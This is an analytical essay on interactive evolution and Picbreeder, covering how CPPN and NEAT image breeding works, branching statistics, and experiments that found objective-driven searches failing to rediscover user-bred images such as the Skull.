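# Human selection of stepping stones in interactive evolution and AI-assisted exploration

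## Background: breeding images by eye, without a target

Interactive evolution is a way to search for pictures, sounds or shapes: a program produces variants, and a person picks which ones become parents of the next batch. It belongs to evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that searches very large spaces of possibilities by copying biological variation and selection. Most evolutionary programs score candidates with a formula, but interactive evolution relies on a person's judgement, so it suits things that people recognise on sight but cannot specify, such as an attractive image. Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, let many people breed images this way and continue from images that others had found.

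A program holds a population of candidates and stores each one as a genotype, a set of coded instructions such as a list of numbers or an equation. It uses the genotype to build the phenotype, the picture a viewer sees. Selection determines which candidates become parents. Variation then copies the parents' instructions with random changes (mutations) and sometimes mixes the instructions of two parents (crossover). The offspring form the next generation, and the process repeats. The computer artist Karl Sims pointed out in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991) that selection acts on the pictures and is generally not random, while variation acts on the code and usually is.

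Populations are smaller when a person does the selecting. According to Sims, conventional genetic algorithms keep populations of 100 to 1,000 or more and let many individuals reproduce. Sims showed the user 20 to 40 pictures and bred from one or two, partly because a person has to look at every candidate. The other reason was that success depended on opinion, so there was no single best answer to miss. An ordinary optimiser fails when it settles on a local optimum, a candidate that is better than its near neighbours but not the best overall, whereas a person breeding pictures may want to keep one.

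### From stick figures to museum floors

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the first program of this kind for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, to show readers how small selected changes add up. Its "biomorphs" were line drawings generated from nine numbers, or "genes". The user clicked on one drawing in a set and got a new set of slight variants. (*The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* (Bullock, 2006) gives nine variants per click; an editor's note to *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* gives fourteen.) After enough clicks, the drawings came to look like insects and flowers. Dawkins later raised the number of genes to sixteen, adding some for symmetry and for repeated body segments, which greatly widened the range of possible shapes. This expansion had to come from the programmer, because users could not add genes by selecting drawings.

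Sims loosened this limit by making the genotype an equation that computes a colour for each pixel. A mutation could replace one function with another, changing the absolute value of X to the cosine of X, or put a term inside a new expression, changing X to X times 0.3. The equations could grow longer during the search, which widened the range of possible pictures. Sims's *Genetic Images* (1993) brought the method to museums. Visitors faced an arc of sixteen screens and stood on sensors in front of the images they liked, and offspring of those images replaced the rest. Choosing one of sixteen pictures five times in a row allows 16⁵ paths, a little over a million, and Sims found that people with different tastes usually ended up with quite different images. The computer also stored images that visitors had chosen repeatedly, so that later visitors could resume from them. In *Galápagos* (1997),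 Sims applied the method to animated three-dimensional creatures, shown on twelve screens in Tokyo.

The field had produced about 250 papers when Takagi surveyed it in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001). Takagi counted 42 on graphic art and animation, 29 on industrial design and 14 on fitting hearing aids. In one experiment the survey describes, people adjusted three lights on a computer-generated figure to give it a requested mood, either by hand or by judging variants that an evolutionary program offered. The program helped people with little or no experience of lighting. It gave experienced designers no significant advantage, because they knew what they wanted and set the lights directly.

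Takagi defines interactive evolution as an evolutionary technique in which a human user replaces the fitness function, the formula that scores candidates. In this account, the user judges how far each output lies from a target they have in mind. Human selection can therefore still involve a target, but the user may keep it, change it partway through, or never have one.

### Objectives, and how they can mislead

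An *objective* is a target or score fixed before the search and used to decide which candidates survive. Besides the biomorphs, *The Blind Watchmaker* describes a program that has one. It starts from random strings of letters and keeps breeding from whichever string is closest to the sentence "Methinks it is like a weasel". Bullock puts the number of possible strings at about 27²⁸, or roughly 10⁴⁰. The program still reaches the sentence because every correct letter raises the score and is also a step towards the full sentence.

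*Deception* occurs when getting closer to an objective, by the objective's own measure, leads the search away from reaching it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them. To escape, a person must first push them further in. A program that scored every move by how close the fingers were to freedom would reject that necessary first step.

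The inward push is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate from which a later discovery descends, whether or not it resembles that discovery. Stanley and Lehman give the vacuum tube as an example in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Early electronic computers ran on vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to build a computer. A committee that funded the tubes for their resemblance to a computer would have stopped early.

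Researchers disagree about how much deception matters. Lehman and Stanley cite researchers who think the problem is overrated, as well as the computer scientist Darrell Whitley, who concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging. They use a working definition in which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm does not reach the objective in a reasonable time. This is usable but slightly awkward, since it identifies deception by the failure that deception should explain. More usefully, they argue that although somebody can usually write a score that rewards the right intermediates for a modest goal, nobody knows what the intermediates for a distant goal look like. Their remedy is novelty search, which keeps candidates because they behave differently from earlier ones.

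*Open-ended search* is search that keeps producing new and meaningful artifacts with no final goal. Biological evolution is the standard example. Beetles, orchids and whales descend from common ancestors, and none of them was a goal. A person playing with biomorphs has no final goal either, but nine numbers and one drawing rule can produce only a limited range of shapes, so the surprises eventually run out. Open-ended search therefore also requires that the variants can become more complicated, which depends on how the program represents a picture.

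### How a small network draws a picture

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) cites a calculation by the researcher Jon McCormack that there are about 10^1,444,944 possible pictures of 500 by 400 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel. Nearly all of them look like television static, so breeding images pixel by pixel would be hopeless. Picbreeder instead breeds compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which are small networks of simple functions that compute each pixel's brightness from its position.

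Stanley proposed these networks in 2006, in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, with embryos in mind. In an embryo, chemical gradients mark out which end is the head and where each body segment lies. Stanley proposed writing such gradients directly as functions of position, without simulating growth. A Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, has the same value at equal distances on either side of its middle, so it gives mirror symmetry. A sine wave repeats, so it gives segments. The program feeds each pixel's coordinates x and y into the network and paints the pixel according to the output. Each connection multiplies the value that passes along it by a weight, and each function takes the sum of its incoming values. Picbreeder's networks also receive the pixel's distance from the centre, use five functions (cosine, sine, Gaussian, identity and sigmoid), and have further outputs for colour.

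A toy network is easy to work by hand. Let both coordinates run from −1 to 1, as Tweraser, Gillespie and Schrum (2018), in *Querying Across Time to Interactively Evolve Animations*, scale them in their own version of Picbreeder. Send x through a weight of 2 into a Gaussian, and y through a weight of 2π into a sine. Then add half of the first, a quarter of the second and a constant 0.25:

brightness = 0.5 · e^(−(2x)²) + 0.25 · sin(2πy) + 0.25

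A brightness of 0 is black and 1 is white. At the centre, the Gaussian is 1 and the sine is 0, so the brightness is 0.75, a light grey. Halfway to the right edge, the Gaussian has dropped to 0.37 and the brightness to 0.43.

| Point (x, y) | Gaussian of x | Brightness | Brightness after the mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
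| (0.5, −1) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

The second and third points match because the Gaussian is symmetric. The fourth matches the second because it lies exactly one wavelength further down. The whole picture is a pale vertical column that fades towards both sides, with two brighter bars across it.

Suppose a mutation adds a connection from x to the sine, with a weight of π, so that the sine's input changes from 2πy to 2πy + πx. Its output rises from 0 to 1 at the right-hand point, falls from 0 to −1 at the left-hand point, and stays the same at the centre, so the bars slant. The picture loses its mirror symmetry but keeps its repetition, since the second and fourth points still have the same value. One new number has changed almost the whole picture in an orderly way, which is why offspring in this system tend to resemble their parents.

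Secretan and colleagues evolved networks for about as many generations as Picbreeder's images took, but selected parents at random. The resulting images had far more structure than pixel noise but resembled nothing recognisable. These are unscored examples, but they suggest that how parents are selected matters as well as the network.

### How the networks grow

The mutation in the table is one of two that the algorithm NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) uses to enlarge a network. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT for tasks such as balancing poles on a moving cart. The first mutation joins two unconnected nodes with a link of random weight. The second switches off an existing link and replaces it with a new node and two links. The link into the node has a weight of 1 and the link out has the old link's weight,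 so the network at first behaves much as it did before.

In the version for pictures, the new node gets a random function, so adding it can change the output more. Suppose the second mutation splits the link between the sine and the output in the toy network. If the new node has the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, the picture stays the same. If it has a Gaussian, its output peaks wherever the sine crosses zero, so the picture has twice as many bars.

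NEAT starts with networks that have no nodes between inputs and outputs. Each addition adds a dimension to the search, so the search starts easy and gets harder only as structure accumulates. NEAT numbers each new piece of structure in order of appearance. When it crosses two networks of different sizes, it lines up the pieces that share a number, which lets it combine the networks sensibly. The original algorithm used a score to select which additions to keep, whereas in image breeding people make that selection by choosing the pictures they like.

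### One session, and why it ends

A Picbreeder user who starts from scratch sees fifteen images from random networks, selects between one and fourteen of them, and presses Evolve. In Tweraser and colleagues' program, the selected parents then pass unchanged into the new generation, and offspring fill the remaining places. Each offspring is either a mutated copy of one parent or a mutated cross between two.

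The user might have chosen the column with level bars only because it was the least dull image on the screen. One of its offspring has slanted bars and looks a little like a feather. The user picks that one and now has a direction to follow. Secretan and colleagues expected this. Some users set out to make something specific, such as an insect, while others select whatever appeals to them, and a surprise in one generation can lead either kind of user to change direction. If nothing on the screen appeals, the user can press Redo to generate the batch again or Back to return to an earlier one. A slider sets the size of the mutations. When the user likes an image enough, Publish puts it on the site.

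User fatigue often ends the search. Takagi gives 10 or 20 generations as the usual maximum for one person, and the screen limits how many candidates each generation can hold. With sounds or films, which people must take in one after another, the limit is memory. A user who sees 15 pictures in each of 20 generations judges 300 in total. Stanley and Miikkulainen's program evaluated 4,755 networks on average before it found one that computes XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on), which is about the smallest problem that needs a hidden node. The comparison is rough, because a person can learn far more from a glance at a picture than a single score conveys, but 300 pictures are still a small sample of the space of possible images.

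Adding more people to each choice does not help much. The Living Image Project, an online experiment that began in 2006, collected 300 votes before breeding each new generation. In 14 months and 8,346 votes it completed 25 generations, and its voters had no way to agree on a direction. Picbreeder addressed this by letting one person continue from another's published image. Other researchers tried to reduce how much the user had to judge. Takagi counted 16 papers on predicting the user's ratings and three on combining interactive evolution with ordinary evolution.

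Because machines do not get bored, they could perhaps do the exploring, in limited runs, while people choose what to pursue. An *exploration service* is an AI system that takes a starting point and a budget, searches, returns a varied archive of candidates and stops. This partly resembles the researcher Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. The hard part is deciding which candidates to keep during a run. The system must do this thousands of times between one human choice and the next, and if it uses a score fixed in advance, it can fail in the same way as the person pulling at the finger trap.

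## Picbreeder: continuing what other people found

Picbreeder largely avoided the problem of choosing which candidates to keep, because it kept every published image, and it let anyone continue from any of them. Secretan and colleagues, who built the site, describe its goal as accumulating images that interest at least one user. An image didn't have to please a majority or resemble a target to stay available.

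### How branching works

*Branching* means starting a new search from an artifact that someone else published, while leaving the original unchanged. On Picbreeder, one user breeds images for a while and presses Publish. The server stores every generation of that session, but visitors see only the final image. A second user who likes it presses Evolve. The program loads a copy of the image's CPPN and uses it to produce the first generation of a new session. When the second user publishes, the new image appears on the site with a link to its parent. A third user can then branch from either image.

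If one user wants to turn a face into a mask and another wants to turn it into a moon, each can branch from their own copy, so they never have to agree. Branching also saves work, since the copy includes all the structure that NEAT has added. In one of Secretan and colleagues' examples, a user needed 40 generations to get from random images to a compelling picture. A user who branched from an existing landscape got a new one in 14 generations, because the shoreline, skyline and general layout were already in place.

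Sharing alone would not have had this effect. On Imagebreeder, another website of the time, users could save their creations to a common pool but could not continue one another's, so no picture could become more complex than one person's patience allowed. Faust, an earlier system that did not use evolution, let people continue one another's saved songs, but they had to edit the notes themselves and so needed some musical knowledge. Picbreeder users only had to pick what they liked. Secretan and colleagues reproduce a family tree that thirty users built without explicitly discussing where it should go.

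### Three years of use

By 1 August 2010, three years after it opened, Picbreeder had received over 85,000 visits and held over 7,500 published images, the product of more than 155,000 selections. Users started 88.1% of these images by branching from another image. The average image took 20.31 generations in its own session, about the limit that Takagi gives for one person, but its full lineage had 151.16 generations, spread over 9.75 ancestor sessions. The medians were 11 generations in the image's own session, 135 generations in total and 7 ancestor sessions.

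Picbreeder listed an image as top-rated if it had at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Of the 763 images that qualified, only about 15 (1.97%) evolved within 20 generations. Secretan and colleagues conclude that branching allowed a deeper search than a single user could manage.

That seems right about depth, but the link between depth and quality is weak. The other top-rated images averaged 153.92 generations, almost the same as images in general. Among images with at least one rating, the correlation between total generations and average rating was only 0.088. Longer lineages did produce larger networks, with correlations of about 0.95 for nodes and 0.97 for connections, but people hardly liked the resulting pictures more. Secretan and colleagues compare this to the *Mona Lisa*, which people still admire as much as later art. A more ordinary explanation is that the average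 image received only 1.37 ratings, which would obscure any relationship. The site also had few shallow images to compare with the deep ones.

The statistics leave out sessions that users abandoned, so they can't show how many failed attempts lay behind each success. They may also overstate how collaborative the site was. Users could branch from their own images as well as other people's, and the median active user influenced nobody else through branching (the mean was 2.30). Some of the long lineages probably came from one person returning many times.

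Picbreeder is better evidence of what a few enthusiasts can do by building on one another's work than of what a crowd can do. The ten users who published the most, about 2% of the total, produced over half of the top-rated images. One person published more than 2,500 images, about a third of everything on the site, and the developers contributed 827. Most visitors only looked at images, even after the developers added a Quick Start button that let people evolve and publish without an account. In his 2014 slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years, so new images were arriving much more slowly than in the first three years.

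Secretan and colleagues also concede that Picbreeder's images do not match the work of expert artists, and suspect that the networks are too small. The average published image had about 50 nodes and 147 connections, and the subtlety of traditional art might need orders of magnitude more. Earlier systems such as Sims's, with built-in effects like blurs and gradients, had already produced abstract images that some people might find more attractive. Picbreeder was unusual because many of its pictures looked like recognisable things, such as fish or faces.

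### Why keep the images that few people rated

Top-rated images differed from the rest in what happened to them afterwards:

| Average per image | All images | Top-rated images |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings received | 1.37 | 4.41 |
| Users who branched from it | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Children that became top-rated | 0.09 | 0.37 |

Secretan and colleagues cite the last row to justify promoting promising images. The second row makes this less clear, because top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children but also attracted about four times as many users. They may have been no better as starting points, and more people may just have tried them. The comparison is rough because the second row counts users, and one user can branch from the same image several times.

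Most top-rated images did not have a top-rated parent. Of the 763 top-rated images, about 280 (37%) did, and the other 480 or so came from parents outside the top-rated list or from random starting images. An image outside the list was much less likely to have a top-rated child, but there were almost nine times as many of them. If the site had allowed branching only from the list, it would have cut off most of the routes by which users reached their favourite pictures.

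Absence from the list was also weak evidence against an image. The list required three ratings and the median image had one, so most images failed to qualify because too few people had rated them. It makes sense to keep every image, because a stored network of 50 nodes takes up very little space and deleting an image also rules out every descendant it might have had.

Keeping an image is only useful if somebody comes across it, though, and nobody was going to look through 7,500 pictures before choosing one.

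### What the front page showed

The front page showed some of the top-rated images, ordered by average rating, and the images that users had branched from most often. A third group showed the newest images with an average rating of at least 3.0, which gave recent work a chance to collect the votes it needed for the top-rated list. The last group was eight images picked at random each time the page loaded, which Secretan and colleagues added so that people would sometimes evolve an image with a low rating or none. Users could also search by tag, or follow an image to its parents and children.

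Three of the four groups therefore directed attention to images that had already done well. This could help newcomers, who might otherwise start from something dull, but it could also make popular images more popular just because they were already popular. Picbreeder's figures can't separate the two effects, because an attractive image would gain ratings and branches even if nobody saw a ranking.

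*Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that does separate them. It had 1,008 participants and 128 isolated collections of black-and-white images, each image 16 pixels square. Each participant saw up to 12 of the latest images in a collection, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels and added the result. This continued for 60 generations. In half of the collections, participants could also see how many times earlier participants had chosen each image. Each of these collections was paired with one that started from the same image but did not show the counts.

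Showing the counts made the collections less diverse, whether researchers measured diversity by ancestry, pixels or what the images appeared to depict. The collections also took longer to move away from their starting images, and success became more unequal. Popularity affected both what people picked and how they edited it. Participants who saw the counts were less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different and more likely to extend an existing pattern.

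Separate raters judged the images from these collections less aesthetic and less creative over the first 48 generations. In the last 12, the gap shrank and may have reversed, although the reversal was not statistically clear. Gautheron and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who make small changes fall behind early on, when most changes improve an image, but are better at preserving good images later, when most changes do damage.

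Picbreeder's list of most-branched images gave its users much the same information as these counts, but I would not assume that the result holds as strongly for Picbreeder.

The experiment's collections held only the 12 latest images, so an image that nobody chose soon disappeared, whereas on Picbreeder it remained and could still appear in the random group. The researchers also asked participants to maximise the chance that others would pick their work. Picbreeder gave users a milder incentive of this kind by ranking them on how many of their recent images had entered the top-rated list.

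### One chooser or many votes

In Picbreeder, one person made the selections in each generation, while in the Living Image Project, which ran at about the same time, everybody took part in them. The two projects are fairly comparable because the Living Image Project also used NEAT to evolve networks that computed colours from a pixel's position.

Each of the project's 25 generations took about 334 votes, and together they add up to little more than one average Picbreeder session. Picbreeder's 7,500 images, at 20.31 generations each, come to about 152,000 generations, so its 155,000 selections produced roughly one generation each. In *Living Image – Generation 24* (2007), a blog post written near the end of the project, the developer wondered whether the images were permanently stuck at their level of complexity or had only reached a temporary plateau. With so few generations, it is hard to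 tell whether pooling people's tastes held the images back or the search had barely started.

DarwinTunes, a music experiment at Imperial College London, ran for much longer. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) reports 2,513 generations and 6,931 listeners. The program held 100 eight-second loops of computer-generated sound. According to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), listeners rated loops in batches of 20, from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". The program paired the ten best loops in each batch to produce 20 new ones, which replaced the whole batch. Each loop's score was an average over several listeners, according to the project's own description, reproduced in OpenEvo's *Darwin Tunes*.

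Pooling listeners' tastes worked quite well. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* recounts that when listeners later compared loops from different generations, appeal had risen quickly for about 600 generations. Then it levelled off. MacCallum and colleagues investigated why with the Price equation, which splits the change between generations into the effect of selection and the effect of offspring differing from their parents. They attributed the stall mostly to the second effect. Either mating broke up pieces of code that worked well together, or good loops had become easy to spoil by mutation.

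DarwinTunes is evidence against the claim that pooling votes must stop a search early, but it does show a drawback of discarding parents. When a good loop had poor offspring, the loop itself was already gone, whereas a Picbreeder user who dislikes a batch can go back to the parent and try again. Keeping the parents might well have made the stall less severe, though the experiment did not test this. The loops could also have become more alike even as their appeal rose. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, thought they sounded like electronic dance music and suspected that this reflected the kind of people who visited the site.

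Lehman and Miikkulainen provide more direct evidence about averaging in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, five cents to rate nine images on a scale from one to five. Five people rated each generation. In preliminary experiments, breeding from the images with the best average rating worked less well than breeding from those that the most people rated highest. Many of the interesting images were divisive, so averaging favoured mediocre ones.

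For example, suppose two people rate an image 5 and three rate it 1, while all five rate another image 3. The first image averages 2.6 and the second 3.0, so averaging selects the second, even though two people loved the first. Counting favourites would give the first image at least some offspring. On Picbreeder, either of the two people who loved it could branch from it.

Averaging therefore loses candidates that a few people like a lot and others dislike. Some of these are surely stepping stones, since a person can have a private reason for continuing an image that looks unremarkable to everyone else. The number is unknown because Lehman and Miikkulainen ran each search for only ten generations and judged the images by their appeal, not by what later descended from them. Picbreeder also averaged ratings for its top-rated list, but a low average there only reduced the attention an image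 received and did not remove it.

### The alien face that became a car

The best-known Picbreeder discovery began with an alien face that another user had bred. In 2007 Stanley branched from it, hoping to get more alien faces. After some rounds of selection, the eyes had moved down the picture and begun to look like wheels. Stanley started selecting for images that looked like a car instead, and soon had a sports car. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, credits this surprise with inspiring novelty search.

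Stanley draws two lessons from breeding a car out of another user's alien face. Someone looking for a car would never have selected the alien face, because it does not look like a car. Stanley also would not have bred the face from scratch, so the car required an earlier user with different interests. Neither user needed to know what the other wanted, but the site had to keep the first user's image.

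Stanley then traced the ancestry of other striking images and found that nearly all of them had come from something that looked completely different, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019). The slides give six more examples, among them a teapot, a penguin and a lamp. Stanley told UCF (2015), the university where Picbreeder began, that almost all of the site's interesting discoveries came from people who were not looking for them. The stronger conclusion in the slides is that people can find things only by not looking for them.

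The last claim is stronger than the evidence. Looking backwards from successful images leaves out users who aimed at something and got it, as well as those who wandered and found nothing. A lineage also records what people selected, which doesn't always show what they wanted. And some lineages are much less surprising. Secretan and colleagues show a sequence of eight images in which a face gradually becomes more elaborate and easier to recognise. A user could have produced it by selecting a more face-like image at each step.

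The breeding tips on the relaunched Picbreeder site suggest a more moderate view. They advise users who have something in mind to look for a starting image with the right structure, even if they don't like the picture. A pair of binoculars might become a face, because its two circles can turn into eyes, and a spaceship's wings can become a butterfly's. The alien face and the car are related in the same way, since both need a matching pair of round shapes. A person can notice such a relation on the screen and change goals to exploit it, which a program that scores images by their overall likeness to a finished car cannot do.

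Stanley's argument can at least be tested by giving a program one of the site's finished images as its target. Users bred two of the best-known images, the Skull and the Butterfly, in 74 and 90 generations. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that NEAT could not rediscover them when they were set as targets.

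## What happened when Picbreeder's images were set as targets

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) chose six greyscale images that users had bred on Picbreeder and had a program try to breed them again. The algorithm (NEAT) and the encoding (CPPNs) had already produced all six images, so both were capable of producing them, although researchers usually blame one or the other when an evolutionary algorithm misses its target.

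### Six targets and a formula

The program used Picbreeder's code for networks and mutations, but a formula replaced the user. Woolley and Stanley raised the population from 15 to 150 and ran the program 20 times per target, for up to 30,000 generations each time.

The formula describes a picture by the brightness of each pixel, on a grid of 128 by 128, and by the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. It compares each of these features in the candidate, c, with the same feature in the target, t:

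d(c, t) = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

The average of d over all features is the error, err, and the candidate's fitness is

f = 1 − err²

A perfect copy scores 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel that is off by 0.1 has a d of 0.39, one off by 0.5 has a d of 0.92, and one that is completely wrong has a d of 0.99. Small errors therefore lower the score sharply, while improving a very wrong pixel to a moderately wrong one raises it only a little.

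A run succeeded if its best image scored above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley say this allows an average error of 5.75%, which doesn't match the formula they print. If every feature is off by the same amount, a score of 0.75 allows an error of about 14%. The 5.75% figure is right if the error is not squared, so the program may have used the unsquared error. Squaring doesn't change which of two candidates scores higher, so the discrepancy mainly affects which runs count as successes. Woolley and Stanley also checked by eye that images above the threshold were reasonable copies.

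They first tried the formula on an easy task, giving the program the finished wiring of the simplest target and letting it evolve only the five connection weights. It reached the threshold in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations. In the main experiment, the program had to evolve the wiring as well. The table compares the users' original images with the program's copies, using averages over the successful runs. Network sizes give the number of functions first, then the number of connections.

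| Target | Original: network size | Original: generations | Copies: successful runs out of 20 | Copies: network size | Copies: generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 and 5 | 1 | 14 | 19.5 and 23.4 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 7 and 7 | 12 | 11 | 20.3 and 26.4 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 10 and 16 | 12 | 1 | 18 and 24 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 9 and 12 | 5 | none | – | – |
| Butterfly | 25 and 75 | 90 | none | – | – |
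| Skull | 23 and 57 | 74 | none | – | – |

Users reached the Skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images in total. Each failed run scored 150 candidates per generation for 30,000 generations, or 4.5 million candidates, about 4,000 times as many.

### Where the runs went wrong

Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target. The Skull's ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and for about seven generations the Eye's ancestors look nothing like an eye. Users kept these images because they liked them. A search that scores images by their similarity to the finished picture rates them low and discards them. The one run that reached the Eye went through images that already resembled it, and took 4,840 generations, compared with 12 for a user.

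They also argue that a target damages the networks even in runs that succeed. The score rises whenever a small area of the picture gets closer to the target, and each of these improvements needs a little extra structure. After many of them, the network draws the right picture but is disorganized. The copies of Simple had more than three times as many functions as the original and almost five times as many connections.

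The network sizes don't entirely fit this account. In the runs that Woolley and Stanley illustrate, the networks ended up with roughly 20 functions and 25 connections almost regardless of the target. One run reached Simple after 440 generations with 17 functions and 23 connections, and another failed after 30,000 generations with 19 and 27. That is far more than Simple needed, but probably too few for the hardest images. None of the failed Skulls and Butterflies had more than 34 connections, while the original Skull had 57 and the original Butterfly had 75. The search seems to have stopped adding structure too early on those targets. This could be another effect of the score, since a new connection often makes a picture worse before it makes it better, or it could be due to the program's settings.

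Part of the difficulty must lie in matching one exact picture, because missing stepping stones don't explain every failure either. Simple was a first-generation image, so it had no ancestors for the program to miss, yet six runs failed to reach it. No run reached Warp, although it took its user only five generations and has a smaller network than the Eye.

### Was the pixel measure to blame?

A pixel-by-pixel comparison is a crude way to judge likeness. If a drawing of a face shifts slightly to the left, most of its fine lines no longer overlap with the original, and a grey smudge might score better. Woolley and Stanley anticipated this objection and reply that a more accurate measure would make the problem worse, because it would penalise the Eye's early ancestors even more severely.

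That reply assumes that the program has to follow the user's path. It could take another, and a measure that responds to overall shape might reward progress along it. Dean and Cheney tried this in *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search* with five targets, including the Skull and the Butterfly. Their measure compares the features an image-recognition network extracts from the evolved image and the target. With plain pixel error, NEAT soon got stuck on simple, blurry shapes. With the new measure, it usually found the right general shape but little detail. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its images averaged 0.44 after 200 generations and 0.50 after 6,500.

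Dean and Cheney got a larger improvement by changing how the program adjusts a network's weights. NEAT changes them at random and keeps the versions that score well. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. Adding gradient descent to NEAT raised the average score to 0.62. Also giving the networks extra wave-like inputs, which help with fine detail, raised it to 0.71, although these inputs had made no improvement on their own.

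Gradient descent can reproduce Picbreeder images even when its only objective is to reduce pixel error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to copy the Skull, the Butterfly and an apple, and the copies look identical to the originals. They first converted each evolved network into a dense one, in which every node feeds every node in the next layer. Then they replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network for 100,000 steps. When they trained the Skull's original, sparser wiring in the same way, all three attempts got stuck.

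The target and the error measure were the same in both cases, and only the wiring differed. Whether a target is deceptive therefore also depends on the encoding and the search method. A dense network gives gradient descent many ways to reduce the error, so the search can keep improving where it would get stuck with a sparse network. Other programs can reach the Skull by aiming at it, although Woolley and Stanley showed that theirs couldn't.

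### Targets chosen in hindsight

The comparison between 1,110 images and 4.5 million also makes Picbreeder look more efficient than it was, because the smaller number covers only the Skull's direct line of descent. Each selection involved 15 images, so the site's roughly 155,000 selections showed users about 2.3 million images, many of which led nowhere. Nobody had asked for the Skull, and users would have been just as happy with thousands of other pictures, whereas the program had to produce one particular picture.

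Woolley and Stanley remark in a footnote that breeding the Skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, though they don't say how many people tried. They add that users who come to Picbreeder wanting a particular image often find it frustrating. They take this difficulty as evidence that people's discoveries don't come from special insight into where good images lie. But it also makes the program's failure less informative, because if people can't find the Skull on purpose either, the experiment mostly shows how hard it is to repeat a chance discovery.

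Woolley and Stanley concede that NEAT discovered the Skull only once. They suggest judging an algorithm by whether it keeps producing interesting things, as Picbreeder did with its dolphins, faces and planets. This is a sensible standard, but they didn't apply it in their experiment. They could have shown people a mix of images from the automated runs and Picbreeder and asked which were worth keeping.

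### Three explanations for Picbreeder's success

Replacing the user with a formula added a target and removed human judgement at the same time. The experiment therefore can't separate three explanations of why Picbreeder found images that the program could not:

- Nobody fixed a target, so nothing ruled out an image for failing to resemble one.
- People recognise promising structure, such as symmetry or a pair of spots that could become eyes, before a formula would reward it.
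- Many people with different tastes continued different images, so the site accumulated a wide variety of starting points.

Woolley and Stanley favour the lack of a target as the explanation for Picbreeder's success. That can't be enough by itself, because Secretan and colleagues also had no target when they selected parents at random, and they got nothing recognisable. Something also has to choose well among the variants. If people who set out to breed the Skull fail, then human recognition isn't enough by itself either.

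A single user bred the Eye, so simple images did not require users with differing tastes. Differing tastes may matter more for images like the Skull, whose lineage involved several users. Kumar and colleagues point out that Picbreeder, unlike standard NEAT, did not sort similar networks into species. In standard NEAT, the members of each species share their scores, which protects unusual networks from competition. Picbreeder left this out because its users already wanted different things. Woolley and Stanley's program did use species, which gave variety some protection, but every species was still evolving towards the same picture.

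Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the task of matching images that users had bred. They used quality diversity, a family of algorithms that keep the best candidate found of each kind, even if other kinds resemble the target more closely. This method matched the images far better than a search guided only by similarity to the target. Their program had a target and no human chooser, so neither condition necessarily prevents success if the search also protects variety.

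The result suggests that variety matters more than the absence of a target, but it comes from a two-page paper that tested only one kind of competing method. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) notes that few studies compare quality diversity with methods that pursue several objectives at once. Those methods would be a harder test because they can also keep candidates that look poor by any single measure.

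A better experiment would separately vary whether there is a target image and whether people or programs choose the parents, and independent judges would rate all the results. It would also have to compare people working alone with people who could branch from one another's images. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to conclude that likeness to a target is a poor rule for choosing parents in NEAT, but not that Picbreeder succeeded because it had no target.

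The broader claim in Stanley's slides, that people can find things only by not looking for them, is now hard to defend. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end. People and AI can therefore reach some ambitious targets by aiming at them, but resemblance to the finished result may still often be a bad guide to the steps on the way.

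### The same picture from a different network

Besides reaching pictures, Picbreeder's users bred new ones from each other's. For breeding, the network that generates a picture matters as much as the picture itself, because it determines what the offspring look like.

Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time in the evolved Skull network and in the copy trained by gradient descent. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. Changing a weight in the trained copy distorted the whole picture in ways a viewer would find meaningless.

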